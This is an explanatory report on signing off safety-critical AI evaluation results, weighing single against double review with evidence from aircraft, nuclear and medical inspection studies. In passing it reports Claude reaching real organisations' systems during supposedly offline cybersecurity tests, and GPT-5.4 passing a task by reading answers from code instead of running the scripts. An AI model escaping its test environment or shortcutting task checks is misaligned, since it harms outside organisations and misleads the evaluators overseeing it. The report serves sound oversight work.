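# One Reviewer or Several: Signing Off Safety-Critical Evaluation Results

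## What is being signed off, and what can a reviewer get wrong?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves by giving it a task and scoring the result. Many evaluations serve ordinary product development, but some test for abilities that could do great harm, such as breaking into well-defended computers or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. A company may release a model or hold it back based on these scores. Scores can be wrong, so the usual precaution, familiar from aircraft maintenance and hospital pharmacies, is a sign-off. A named person inspects the evidence and records an approval, and nobody may use the result without that approval.

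A cautious organisation may want a second reviewer to sign off. The value of a second review depends on what the first reviewer is likely to overlook, which depends on what evidence a reviewer of AI evaluations has.

### What depends on a result

OpenAI writes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a post about faulty coding tests, that accurate measurement matters for deployment and safety decisions, "including decisions under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework". The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases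 a model at the High level, and while it is still developing one at the Critical level.

Every model that the framework covers goes through automated evaluations before release. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for these in advance, which are scores that signal that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. Staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report for an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends next steps. If the scores stay under their thresholds, the group may conclude that the model has reached neither level and recommend no further action. The most worrying defects are therefore probably those that lower a score, because a wrongly low score can end the inquiry, whereas a wrongly high one tends to lead to more testing, in which somebody may well find the mistake.

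These levels affect which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, reports that the company put its Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity after running additional evaluations. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, which required stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review at each step from research to internal use to public deployment, so results now matter well before release. The framework's wording may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting it.

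### From task to release decision

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an evaluation task as a single test with set inputs and success criteria. Each attempt at the task is a trial. A grader, which may be code, another AI model or a person, scores the attempt. The transcript is the full record of the attempt, including what the system wrote, which tools it called and what they returned. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the test environment, because the two may not match. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

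Before any model runs, a reviewer can check the task's instructions against the grader. OpenAI did this for a widely used set of coding tasks and found four common faults. Three of them mostly lower scores: some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, some instructions left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced, and a few instructions pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. The fourth inflates scores, because some tests checked so little that half-finished work could pass.

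Defects in an evaluation can change its score substantially. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the computations in published research. Then a researcher at the company noticed, among other problems, that the grader marked "96.12" wrong because it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after repairs, though part of the rise came from Anthropic's switch to a less restrictive scaffold (the software that lets a model act through tools). Even so, a reviewer who had signed off the 42% would have approved a badly misleading score.

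The test environment is the set of computers and connections that the system can reach while it works on the task. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its model, Claude, had got into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. The prompt described a simulation with no internet access, but the configuration of the environment left the internet open, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), and the earliest incidents dated from April. Willison (2026) notes that a similar accident at OpenAI the week before prompted Anthropic to look. Anthropic began its transcript review on July 23 and had identified all three incidents by the next day, although some of the evidence had existed for three months.

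Transcripts can also reveal faults that don't show in a score. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built software to search transcripts for four kinds of defect: answers that the model could find without working them out, tools that failed, questions open to guessing, and unclear instructions about the form of the answer. In one case, from CORE-Bench, the model was told to run three scripts in order and then report the labels of two lines in the resulting plot. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read the labels from the plotting script's code and never ran the scripts, which would look like a success on a score sheet. A human grader gave this the worst mark on the rubric, reserved for defects that affect whether a task counts as passed.

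But nobody can read everything. Mohl and colleagues cite runs of 100 million to a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per task. Records can also be incomplete, and *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) warns that logs without screenshots, tool responses or timestamps can make a later diagnosis impossible. A fault in the scoring code may not show up in the transcript at all.

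*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) gives the best example of that last problem. Liu rechecked two public rankings of AI agents from their published files. On one of them, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points on airline customer-service tasks that involve a database. The grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and the general-purpose agent often closed its conversations in a way that did not count as an ending. The grader therefore scored only 51% of its episodes, compared with 98% of the specialised agent's, and the system stored the rest as failures. When Liu graded the missing episodes under the benchmark's own rule, the general-purpose agent rose from 0.30 to 0.43, tying the specialised agent.

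An incorrect zero looks exactly like a real failure, so a reviewer could not have spotted the errors in the published scores. The archived records could mislead a reviewer too. To work out the right answer, the grader replayed the correct actions through the same environment, and the software then logged those actions as the agent's own. Liu found such additions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had called no tools, but the record showed the complete correct sequence. Only recomputing the scores from the lower-level logs exposed the errors, which the leaderboard's maintainers later reproduced on their own archive.

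Next, somebody turns the scores into a written claim, for instance that a model gives a novice no meaningful help with a biological weapon. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what a company should disclose when it reports chemical and biological tests, including the exact model version, the safety measures active during testing, the number of runs, and which results would have ruled a dangerous capability in or out. A reviewer can check the claim against these details. For example, a low score from a model with its refusals switched on is weak evidence about what the model could do for somebody who got round them. McCaslin and colleagues stress that their standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a report could satisfy every item and still rest on a broken grader. They also note that the teams running and reviewing these evaluations often work under intense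 time pressure.

Some companies want the written claim to matter more. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for safety cases, which are structured arguments about risk that set out their evidence, but treats them as an aspiration for now.

The people who decide on release mostly see the written claim. They can question the method or ask for deeper tests, but they work least closely with the logs, and a defect that everyone else has missed will probably look to them like a finding.

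### Misses, false alarms and kinds of review

A defect is anything in the material under review that a reviewer should have caught, such as a broken test, a wrong score, or a conclusion the scores do not support. Deciding whether something is a defect can take judgement. In a hacking test that Mohl and colleagues examined, a model passed with the help of a secret key it had apparently memorised in training, and the human grader was unsure whether this was a clear violation or fair use of public knowledge.

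Leaving such cases aside, a reviewer can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a defect that the reviewer passes, and the miss rate is the share of defects missed. A false alarm is a flag on a sound item, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound items flagged. Many studies instead report the complements of these rates, sensitivity (the share of defects caught) and specificity (the share of sound items passed). Prevalence is the share of items that contain a defect. It describes the material, not the reviewer, but it strongly affects how useful the reviewer's flags are.

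In single review one person inspects the material, and in double review two people do. Double reviews differ in what the second reviewer knows about the first review. In an independent check, the second reviewer does not know the first reviewer's findings or working. In a primed check, the second reviewer has already received information from the first that may influence the verdict. In a blinded review, the second reviewer does not know the first verdict. This is a weaker condition than independence, because the second reviewer may still have received the first reviewer's selection of suspicious passages, which is a strong hint about where to look.

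Real procedures mix these. When OpenAI had five engineers review each suspect coding task, the engineers first formed a judgement from the task, the tests and the reference solution, then consulted an automated pipeline's analysis. Only their initial judgement, not their final label, was independent of that analysis. An automated filter had also chosen the tasks, so an engineer who knew this had reason to suspect every one.

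Mohl and colleagues used both arrangements in one study. Their human reviewers graded 770 transcripts without any output from the detection software and another 742 with that output available. The study then judged the software against the reviewers' grades for the second batch. If the output influenced those grades at all, the measured agreement makes the software look somewhat better than it is.

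Independence in this sense describes only how the reviewers work. Two reviewers who never speak to each other can still miss the same defect. If both had read the airline records with the grader's actions mixed in, both might well have credited the agent with work it never did.

### Two purposes of a sign-off

People usually justify a sign-off as a way of finding defects, but it also makes somebody answerable. If the result later proves wrong, others can ask the person who approved it what they checked and why they were satisfied.

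A second signature may serve one of these purposes and not the other. If a senior manager signs after reading a one-page summary, the company gains another answerable person but learns almost nothing new about the evaluation. In Liu's audit, by contrast, an outsider who had not approved the scores, and would not have had to answer for them, found errors that the maintainers had published. The maintainers confirmed the errors and posted warnings within five weeks, but the archived numbers stayed as they were.

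OpenAI partly separates review from approval. Its advisory group reviews the safeguards, and its leadership, according to OpenAI, makes the final decision. Leadership approval makes it clear who chose to go ahead. Whether it also catches mistakes depends on what the leaders read before they approve.

### One reviewer and 1,000 transcripts

Suppose a reviewer must sign off an evaluation with 1,000 transcripts, 20 of which contain a defect that would change the result (a prevalence of 2%). If the reviewer catches 75% of defects and wrongly flags 5% of sound transcripts, they catch 15 defects (0.75 × 20), miss 5, and raise 49 false alarms (0.05 × 980).

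| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 49 | 64 |
| Passed | 5 | 931 | 936 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The reviewer is right about 95% of the sound transcripts, but only 15 of the 64 flags, or 23%, point to a real defect. Sound transcripts are so common that even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones. Among the transcripts that pass, about one in 187 is defective, down from one in 50 before review, but these still include five that would change the result.

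The figures are illustrative but not unrealistic. When Mohl and colleagues calculated how many transcripts they needed, they assumed that human graders catch 80% of defects, and they called that assumption conservative. They also concede that their graders may have missed some defects.

The table has a row for missed defects only because the example stipulates that there are 20. In a real review, the reviewer hands in 64 flags without knowing whether they missed five defects or none. Measuring a miss rate requires collecting many confirmed defects and checking how many the reviewer caught. Mohl and colleagues say a usable estimate needs about 100, which means screening around 1,000 transcripts if 10% are defective, or about 5,000 if 2% are.

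The example also treats every defect as a separate thing to find, which is often too pessimistic. A grader that skips conversations with an unusual ending will cause the same defect in hundreds of transcripts, and a reviewer who understands one of them can find the rest. But if a fault shows in none of the transcripts, 75% is far too optimistic.

Prevalence can be much lower than 2%. Willison quotes Anthropic's count for its July search, in which six of 141,006 evaluation runs were involved in the three incidents. If those six were the only defects, a reviewer with a 5% false alarm rate would have raised about 7,000 false alarms. After a fourth incident came to light, Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

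## How often does one careful reviewer miss a defect?

The imaginary reviewer of 1,000 transcripts missed a quarter of the defects, which is ordinary by industrial standards. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, gives a typical error rate of 20% to 30% for complex inspection tasks, a range that dates back to Drury and Fox (1975). These errors include false alarms, but misses are usually much more common. The lowest rate the paper cites is about 1 in 1,000, from Swain and Guttmann (1983), and it applies mainly to very simple tasks where the inspector accepts or rejects an item at a glance.

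The lower figure is too optimistic for a person checking an AI evaluation, who has to compare instructions, logs and scores. But the engineers who design a product often write its inspection procedure too, and according to See and colleagues they tend to assume that inspectors will catch everything.

### 82 inspectors of nuclear weapon parts

Judi See works at Sandia National Laboratories, which does engineering for the US nuclear weapons programme. For *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, See had 82 inspectors from that programme examine 140 small foil tabs for eight kinds of defect. The tabs came from components that matter for both detonation and safety. *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014), a set of slides presented while the work was under way, describes the design. Each inspector had at least a year of regular inspection work and trained on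 the tabs until they reached 90% accuracy. They then judged 100 tabs, at about a minute each, and rated their confidence in each verdict.

The inspectors rejected 85% of the defective tabs and also 35% of the good ones. Their overall accuracy was therefore at most 85%, whatever the mix of good and bad tabs, which is lower than at the end of their training. See compares the 85% with an industry average of 80% and concludes that these inspectors were not vastly better, and that they rejected an unusual number of good parts to reach that rate. Accuracy also varied by type of defect, from roughly 10% for one type to 90% for another in the preliminary results, so an average miss rate can hide a type that inspectors hardly ever catch.

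The remaining 40 tabs were used to test a limited form of second review, in which an inspector rechecked only tabs that an earlier inspector had judged with low or medium confidence. See found in the full results that this was neither effective nor efficient, although the slides suggested it might help. One likely reason is that the second inspector never sees defects that the first inspector missed with high confidence.

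### Twelve inspectors and one Boeing 737

The best record of how inspectors miss defects is the Federal Aviation Administration's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996). Twelve experienced inspectors from four airlines each spent two days on ten inspection tasks in an Albuquerque hangar where Sandia keeps an old Boeing 737 for research. They all worked from the same job cards, which set out the area to inspect and what to look for. Observers filmed them and wrote down their findings, so mistakes in paperwork did not affect the results.

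In one task, the inspectors searched metal panels with 117 cracks of known length running out from under the rivets. Each inspector found between 22 and 77 of the cracks, and most found fewer than half. In another task, eleven of the inspectors checked 98 brackets inside the fuselage, 24 of which were cracked. The median inspector found 17 of the cracked brackets, a miss rate of 29%, while the best found 21 and the worst found 12.

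Inspectors' performance on the panels did not predict their performance on the brackets, so someone appointed as a reviewer for being reliable on one kind of material may be mediocre on another. Formal qualification helped only a little. In a follow-up with 24 maintenance workers on mostly the same panels, qualified inspectors found 53% of the cracked rivets and unqualified colleagues found 44%. Years later, Wenner and Spencer, in *The impact of instructions on aircraft visual inspection performance*, tested 42 inspectors on a 737 and again found wide differences in how long they took and what they detected.

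All twelve inspectors reported a crack that had broken one of the aircraft's frames in two, but only three reported a clearly visible crack about five inches away. Some had probably stopped looking once they found the larger crack, and at least one moved on because he expected mechanics to splice the whole frame anyway. Another inspector was so sure he would find a crack at a certain spot that he fetched a magnifying glass to look for it, and he missed a 1.5-inch crack three inches above.

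Instructions did not reliably prevent misses. One job card had a drawing of a typical crack, and the aircraft had a crack in exactly that place, partly hidden by other parts. Five of the twelve inspectors found it. One of the five credited the drawing, but some of the others had glanced at their cards at the start and then put them aside.

Many of the cracks in the study were smaller than the size that manufacturers and airlines count on an inspector to find, and airlines repeat their inspections, so the results don't show that airliners fly with half their dangerous cracks undetected. The Federal Aviation Administration even suggests that many of the cracks were so obscure that it is hard to explain how anyone found them at all. The study is better evidence about how inspectors differ, and why they miss defects, than about the safety of aircraft.

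### Separating skill from caution

A reviewer who flags everything will never miss a defect, so a miss rate means little without the false alarm rate. Signal detection theory uses both rates to measure separately how well a reviewer can tell defective items from sound ones and how much evidence the reviewer requires before flagging an item.

The theory supposes that each item gives the reviewer a numerical level of suspicion. The levels for sound items follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The levels for defective items follow a bell curve of the same width but with a higher mean. The distance between the two means is called d′ ("d-prime"). If d′ is 0, the reviewer can't tell the two kinds of item apart, and if it is 4, the curves hardly overlap.

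The reviewer flags every item whose suspicion level is above some threshold. The hit rate is the share of the defective curve above the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of the sound curve above it. Working backwards from the two rates gives the distance:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The example reviewer has a hit rate of 0.75 and a false alarm rate of 0.05. Since z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.05) is −1.64, d′ is about 2.3.

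This reviewer could miss fewer defects by flagging more readily, without becoming more skilled. The table shows how the results for the 1,000 transcripts, 20 of which are defective, would change if the threshold moved and d′ stayed the same.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Defects missed (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 1% | 10 | 10 |
| As in the example | 75% | 5% | 5 | 49 |
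| Loose | 90% | 15% | 2 | 147 |
| Very loose | 95% | 25% | 1 | 245 |

Each additional defect caught adds more false alarms than the last. Loosening the threshold from the example's level catches three more defects but adds about 100 false alarms, and catching a fourth adds about 100 more. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long it takes to check a flag and how bad it would be to miss the defect.

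The inspectors in See's study had a hit rate of 85% and a false alarm rate of 35%. By the same arithmetic, that gives a d′ of about 1.4, well below the example reviewer's. At a false alarm rate of 5%, inspectors with that d′ would catch only about 41% of defects. Their high hit rate therefore came largely from their willingness to reject parts, which may be reasonable for nuclear weapon components. The d′ is rough because it is calculated as though the 82 inspectors were one person.

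The Boeing results don't fit this simple version of the theory. On the panels, one inspector found 69 cracks and made 2 false calls, while another found 73 and made 40. If the inspectors differed only in their thresholds, the one who made twenty times as many false calls should have found far more than four extra cracks.

The videos help explain this because they show when an inspector paused over a rivet and moved the torch or their head for a better view. The researchers could therefore tell whether the inspector had failed to notice a missed crack or had noticed it and dismissed it. In the usable footage, neither of these two inspectors dismissed a real crack after pausing over it. The cracks they missed were ones they never stopped to examine, so being more suspicious of the rivets they did examine would not have helped.

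A better model therefore treats inspection as a search followed by a decision:

hit rate = chance of noticing the defect × chance of then judging it correctly

Among inspectors with usable videos, the chance of noticing ranged from 44% to 69%. The chance of judging correctly ranged from 44% to 100%, and most inspectors were near the top of that range. One inspector noticed 46% of the cracked rivets and correctly judged 83% of those, for a hit rate of 38%. See and colleagues report that this kind of model predicted both hits and false alarms well in nearly all of 11 data sets, and describe search as the part of inspection most likely to go badly.

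A transcript reviewer can't catch defects in passages they don't look at. Someone who skims past 40% of the relevant passages can catch at most 60% of the defects, however good their judgement. Asking them to be stricter would mostly add false alarms.

### Why rare defects get missed more often

The previous calculations assume that the reviewer behaves the same way however many defects there are. In practice, reviewers adapt to how often they find something. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. The volunteers missed tools far more often when tools were rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

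Searchers seem to miss rare targets for two reasons. They demand more evidence before they report a target, and they give up sooner when they haven't found one. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity typically lowers false alarms as well as hits, as one would expect if people were raising their thresholds. Giving up early hurts the search itself, so a lower threshold would not recover the targets missed that way. Some laboratory misses are just hasty key presses, which people can correct if they get a second chance to answer, so the effect is less alarming for a reviewer who can change a verdict before signing.

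A reviewer can raise the threshold without being careless. Suppose the example reviewer, with a d′ of 2.3 and a prevalence of 2%, wanted to make as few mistakes as possible, counting a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. The best threshold would be so high that the reviewer caught only 6 of the 20 defects. They would make about 16 mistakes (14 misses and 2 false alarms), compared with 54 at their original threshold. Praising reviewers for accuracy therefore gives them a reason to use a threshold that misses most of the defects.

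The best threshold for flagging a transcript depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The original threshold is best if a miss is about 16 times as bad. If it is 100 times as bad, the reviewer should flag about 20% of sound transcripts and would catch about 93% of the defects. An organisation that wants the reviewer to flag this many probably has to ask for it, and has to avoid counting every false alarm against the reviewer.

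Reviewers can miss very rare defects much more often than common ones. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare and common items were different objects, so some of the gap may come from how easy each object was to see. Players also have less at stake than airport staff.

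Mitroff also points out that a target can be common as a category while each form of it is rare. Cancer appears in roughly 0.5% to 1% of screening mammograms, but a particular sign of cancer may be ten times rarer. Evaluation defects are probably similar. A reviewer may see broken tools every day but never have seen a model reach the real internet from a supposedly closed test. In Anthropic's July search, the affected runs were about 0.004% of the total, or around one thirty-fifth of the cut-off for Mitroff and Biggs's rarest items.

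In factories where only one item in a million is defective, See and colleagues write, human detection becomes ineffective, so quality engineers look for conditions that lead to defects rather than the defects themselves. One such condition is a measurement that has drifted from its usual average. For an AI evaluation, the equivalent might be to test whether the environment can reach the internet before any run starts. That test takes minutes, and reviewers don't then have to spot an odd connection among 100,000 transcripts.

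### Fatigue and time on task

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for infrequent events, also tends to decline over a long session. See and colleagues cite a recommendation to limit continuous visual inspection to two hours because of this decline. They also warn about time pressure and overlong shifts. Inspectors miss defects when they have too little time for each item, but giving them too much leads to false alarms.

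The Boeing results are mixed on whether slower inspectors do better. Time spent on the panels did not predict how many cracks an inspector found. Inspectors who were slow across all the tasks found more of the cracked brackets. However, the three best at that task had inspected 737s more recently than the rest, so familiarity may explain part of the difference.

If a transcript takes ten minutes to read, 1,000 transcripts take about 167 hours, or 84 sessions under a two-hour limit. No single reviewer will do that in the week before a release. A lone reviewer will instead read faster, read a sample or work long past the limit, and each of these is likely to raise the miss rate. The two-hour limit comes from visual inspection, and reading may tire people more quickly or more slowly.

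### From looking to reading

A defect in a transcript may not be visible in any one place, unlike a crack, which anyone can see by looking at the right spot under a good light. In the CORE-Bench case, no single line shows that the model never ran the scripts, and a reader can tell only by comparing the task with everything the model did. Programmers inspecting code have a similar difficulty, since a line can look normal and still contradict a requirement written elsewhere.

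Medicine is a closer comparison, because clinicians have to read a patient's history and make a judgement. In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) asked three physicians and three nurse practitioners to grade 500 readings that patients had taken at home, such as blood pressure and weight. The four grades ran from "not an issue" to "emergency". Three clinicians graded each reading independently, with up to a year of notes and no time limit.

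The study also mixed 20 of each clinician's own cases back in for regrading. On average, the clinicians agreed with themselves on 75.8% of them. The most consistent clinician matched on 19 of 20 and the least consistent on 11. Each of the 20 cases appeared five times, and it is unclear from the paper whether a match required all five grades to be the same. If it did, the clinicians were more consistent than the figure suggests.

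Two clinicians grading the same reading agreed 59.7% of the time on average. If every reading has one correct grade, at least one clinician was wrong in the roughly 40% of cases where they disagreed, so at least 20% of all the grades were wrong. The true error rate could be higher, because two clinicians can agree on a wrong grade. It could also be lower if some readings have no single correct grade, which seems plausible for patients on the border between two levels.

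Kim and colleagues' study also gives a rough miss rate. They compared each clinician with the other two who had graded the same reading, using only readings on which those two agreed. When the other two said "emergency", the clinician under test agreed in 24 of 40 cases, a miss rate of 40%. One nurse practitioner rated only 1 of 8 emergencies as emergencies but caught 20 of 21 cases that needed attention within a day. This clinician found the problems but misjudged how urgent they were.

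There are reasons to treat these numbers with caution. The authors work for AnsibleHealth, which built the AI system that the study compares with the clinicians, and the system looks better if the clinicians look unreliable. Forty emergencies is a small sample, and the "correct" answer was the opinion of two colleagues. The clinicians also knew that nobody would use their grades to treat a patient, which may have made them less careful than usual.

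Still, the pattern fits the evidence from factories. Experienced people working carefully often disagree with one another and with their own earlier verdicts, and they differ a great deal in how many defects they catch. The same is probably true of people who review long transcripts. Mohl and colleagues assume that their graders catch 80% of defects, which is in line with the industrial average. The Boeing inspectors' results suggest that this figure could be too high for long material in which most of the work is searching.

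None of this gives a miss rate for transcripts. Transcript readers have some advantages over aircraft inspectors, since they can search for a word, reread a passage and recompute a score, but the transcript may be incomplete or wrong. Colin Drury, who helped develop the model of search and decision, calls auditing "merely inspection applied to systems", and that seems a fair description of evaluation review. But we can't tell from an analogy whether a particular team misses 10% of its defects or 50%, and a team that misses 50% needs very different safeguards from one that misses 10%.

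### Measuring a miss rate with planted defects

Good reviewers may be hard to pick in advance. Ann Speed, one of See's co-authors, and her team studied what makes a good airport screener in seven studies with more than 1,000 officers at ten airports. They looked at age, eyesight, spatial reasoning, general intelligence and standard laboratory search tasks, but no test or group of tests explained more than 4% of the variation in the officers' accuracy. If that holds for other kinds of review, an organisation has little choice but to measure people on the work itself.

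Airports measure how often security officers miss threats with a technique called threat image projection. While an officer screens real luggage, the X-ray machine's software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the officer flags the bag, a message explains that the threat was artificial. If the officer lets it through, the software records a miss and notifies the officer. Because the software keeps a record of every artificial threat, it can calculate a hit rate for each officer, which would be impossible with real threats that nobody noticed.

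Suppose the software adds an artificial threat to one bag in 200. After 20,000 bags, an officer has been shown 100 of these threats, and if they caught 80, their estimated miss rate is 20%. That estimate is subject to chance, and the true rate probably lies between 13% and 29%. If the officer had been shown only 20 and caught 16, the range would be about 8% to 42%. An officer who caught all 20 could still have a miss rate of nearly 14%. To show with the same confidence that they miss fewer than 1% of threats, an officer would have to catch about 300 in a row.

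A team that reviews AI evaluations could do the same. Someone who takes no part in the review copies some sound transcripts and damages the copies in realistic ways, for example by changing a score, replacing a tool's reply with an error, or deleting a step that the model needed to take. They keep a list of the changes and mix the altered transcripts in with the rest. After the review, the team compares the flags with the list and removes the planted transcripts before calculating any results.

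The team can also use the measured rate to estimate how many real defects the reviewer missed. Further checks would show that 15 of the example reviewer's 64 flags were correct. If the same reviewer had caught 75% of the planted defects, the team could estimate that there were 15 ÷ 0.75 = 20 real defects, and that the reviewer had missed about five of them.

But planting many defects makes the measured miss rate lower than it would be in ordinary work, because reviewers catch a larger share of defects when defects are common. Adding 100 defective transcripts to a batch of 1,000 with 20 real defects, for example, raises the prevalence from 2% to about 11%. Airports avoid this problem by spreading artificial threats over many bags, and a team could likewise plant a few defects in every batch over several months. Regular planting may also help reviewers improve, since seeing a type of defect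 occasionally, with feedback, seems to help people catch it. The benefit does not carry over well to types that nobody plants.

The estimate also assumes that planted defects are as hard to find as real ones, but experience in the nuclear industry suggests they may not be. American nuclear plants use ultrasound to look for cracks in welds, and examiners must first pass blind tests on samples with known flaws. *Human Factors in Nondestructive Examination* (Sanquist, Morrow and colleagues, 2022) describes notable failures in the field despite these tests. At the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, examiners found cracks in 2007 that were already present in the data from 1999 and 2005. At North Anna in Virginia, examiners missed five large flaws in a steam generator weld, which were discovered only when the weld leaked during machining. The standard test samples did not include welds of that shape.

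A team can plant only the kinds of defect it has already thought of. Before Liu's audit, perhaps nobody would have thought to plant a record in which the grader's own actions appeared as the agent's, so a reviewer who caught every planted defect could still have signed off those airline results.

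## How much should a second reviewer add in theory?

Suppose a second reviewer, as good as the first, checks the same 1,000 transcripts, and the team investigates anything that either of them flags. Each reviewer misses 25% of the 20 defects. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given defect is 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25%. On average, 1.25 defects get past the pair, compared with 5 for a single reviewer. A third reviewer would bring that down to about 0.3.

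This is probably too optimistic, because it requires the reviewers' misses to be statistically independent, and an independent check doesn't guarantee that. Watson and Sides (2018) observe in *Check Mate* that high-hazard industries trust two-person checks despite a lack of evidence that they work. How far that trust is justified depends largely on how often two people miss the same thing.

### Dependence in nuclear safety analysis

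Nuclear engineers estimate how likely it is that one worker makes a mistake and a colleague fails to catch it, so they have had to put numbers on how much one error depends on the other. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, call it "most unusual" for the errors of a worker and a checker to be independent. In their example, an operator forgets to open each of two adjacent valves 1% of the time. Both would stay closed once in 10,000 times if the errors were independent, but once in 100 times if an operator who forgot one valve always forgot the other.

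Their method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), has five levels of dependence. An analyst judges which level applies from how close together the two tasks are and how similar the people are in training, status and responsibility. A formula for that level then gives the chance that the second person fails if the first has failed. In the table, p is each reviewer's miss rate without dependence.

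| Dependence | Second reviewer's miss rate after a first miss | Both miss, if p = 25% | Both miss, if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 6.25% | 0.01% |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 7.2% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 8.9% | 0.15% |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 15.6% | 0.51% |
| Complete | 1 | 25% | 1% |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that the formulas are all versions of one equation:

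second miss rate = a + (1 − a) × p

One interpretation is that the second reviewer is certain to repeat the first reviewer's miss in some share, *a*, of cases and behaves independently in the rest. The share is 5% for low dependence, 14.3% for moderate and 50% for high. In the running example, 1.4, 1.8 and 3.1 defects respectively get past both reviewers.

Dependence matters much more when the reviewers are very good. If each reviewer misses 25% of defects, a second review cuts the miss rate by a factor of 4 if the reviews are independent and 3.5 if dependence is low. If each misses 1%, the factor is 100 with independence, 17 with low dependence and 2 with high dependence. Measured in defects caught, dependence removes the same share of the second reviewer's contribution in both cases (5% if it is low, half if it is high). But an organisation that needs a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 can't reach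 it by pairing two reviewers who each miss 1 in 100, unless their misses are almost perfectly independent.

Yang and Park write that the handbook assigned the 5%, 14.3% and 50% without a documented technical basis and recommended revising them when data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park tried to estimate the share from the errors of students who were starting up a simulated reactor, and their preliminary estimates for eight pairs of actions range from 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on only one or two students who got both actions wrong, and if Yang and Park left out pairs that no student got wrong together, the estimates are too high. The estimates also concern two actions by the same person, so they give little guidance about two reviewers.

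SPAR-H, a simpler nuclear method, borrows THERP's dependence levels. In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, Whaley and Kelly (2012) say analysts should normally assume at least moderate dependence for a second checker and high dependence for a third. With these minimums, the number of missed defects in the example falls from 5 to 1.8 with a second reviewer and 1.1 with a third, whereas three independent reviewers would miss 0.3. Whaley and Kelly restrict the rule to checkers who stand over the worker's shoulder, so it is probably too pessimistic for people who read transcripts separately.

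They also distinguish slips, where somebody understands the situation but does the wrong thing, from mistakes, where somebody misunderstands it. A mistake makes the next error more likely unless new information corrects the misunderstanding, while a slip doesn't. By the same reasoning, a colleague may well read a line that a tired reviewer skipped, but could easily misread the same ambiguous passing criterion if both work from the same document.

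### Why some defects get past everybody

Separate reviewers miss the same defects partly because some defects are harder to find. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect in 1985 for computer programs. Shryane (2003) recounts in *Human Error in the Design of a Safety-Critical System* that engineers had hoped versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently, making a system that ran them together extremely reliable. In experiments, however, the versions tended to fail on the same inputs, because the difficult parts of the problem were difficult for all the teams.

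The same thing happens in the running example if the 20 defects are not equally hard to find. Suppose each reviewer has a 5% chance of missing each of 10 easy defects and a 45% chance of missing each of 10 hard ones. The average miss rate is still 25%. Both reviewers miss an easy defect 0.25% of the time (0.05²) and a hard one 20.25% of the time (0.45²). The average is 10.25%, or about 2 of the 20 defects, well above the 6.25% from the simple calculation.

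In general, for two reviewers who find the same defects easy and hard:

chance that both miss = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across defects

Here the variance is 0.04, and 0.0625 + 0.04 = 0.1025. A variance is never negative, so any difference in difficulty makes the pair worse than the simple calculation suggests.

Defects that the first reviewer misses are more likely to be hard ones. In the example, 90% of them are hard, so the second reviewer misses 41% of them, rather than the 25% expected if the two reviewers' misses were independent. In THERP's terms, that is a share of about 21%, between moderate and high dependence, even though neither reviewer has influenced the other. Hiding the first verdict doesn't reduce this dependence, because it comes from the difficulty of the material.

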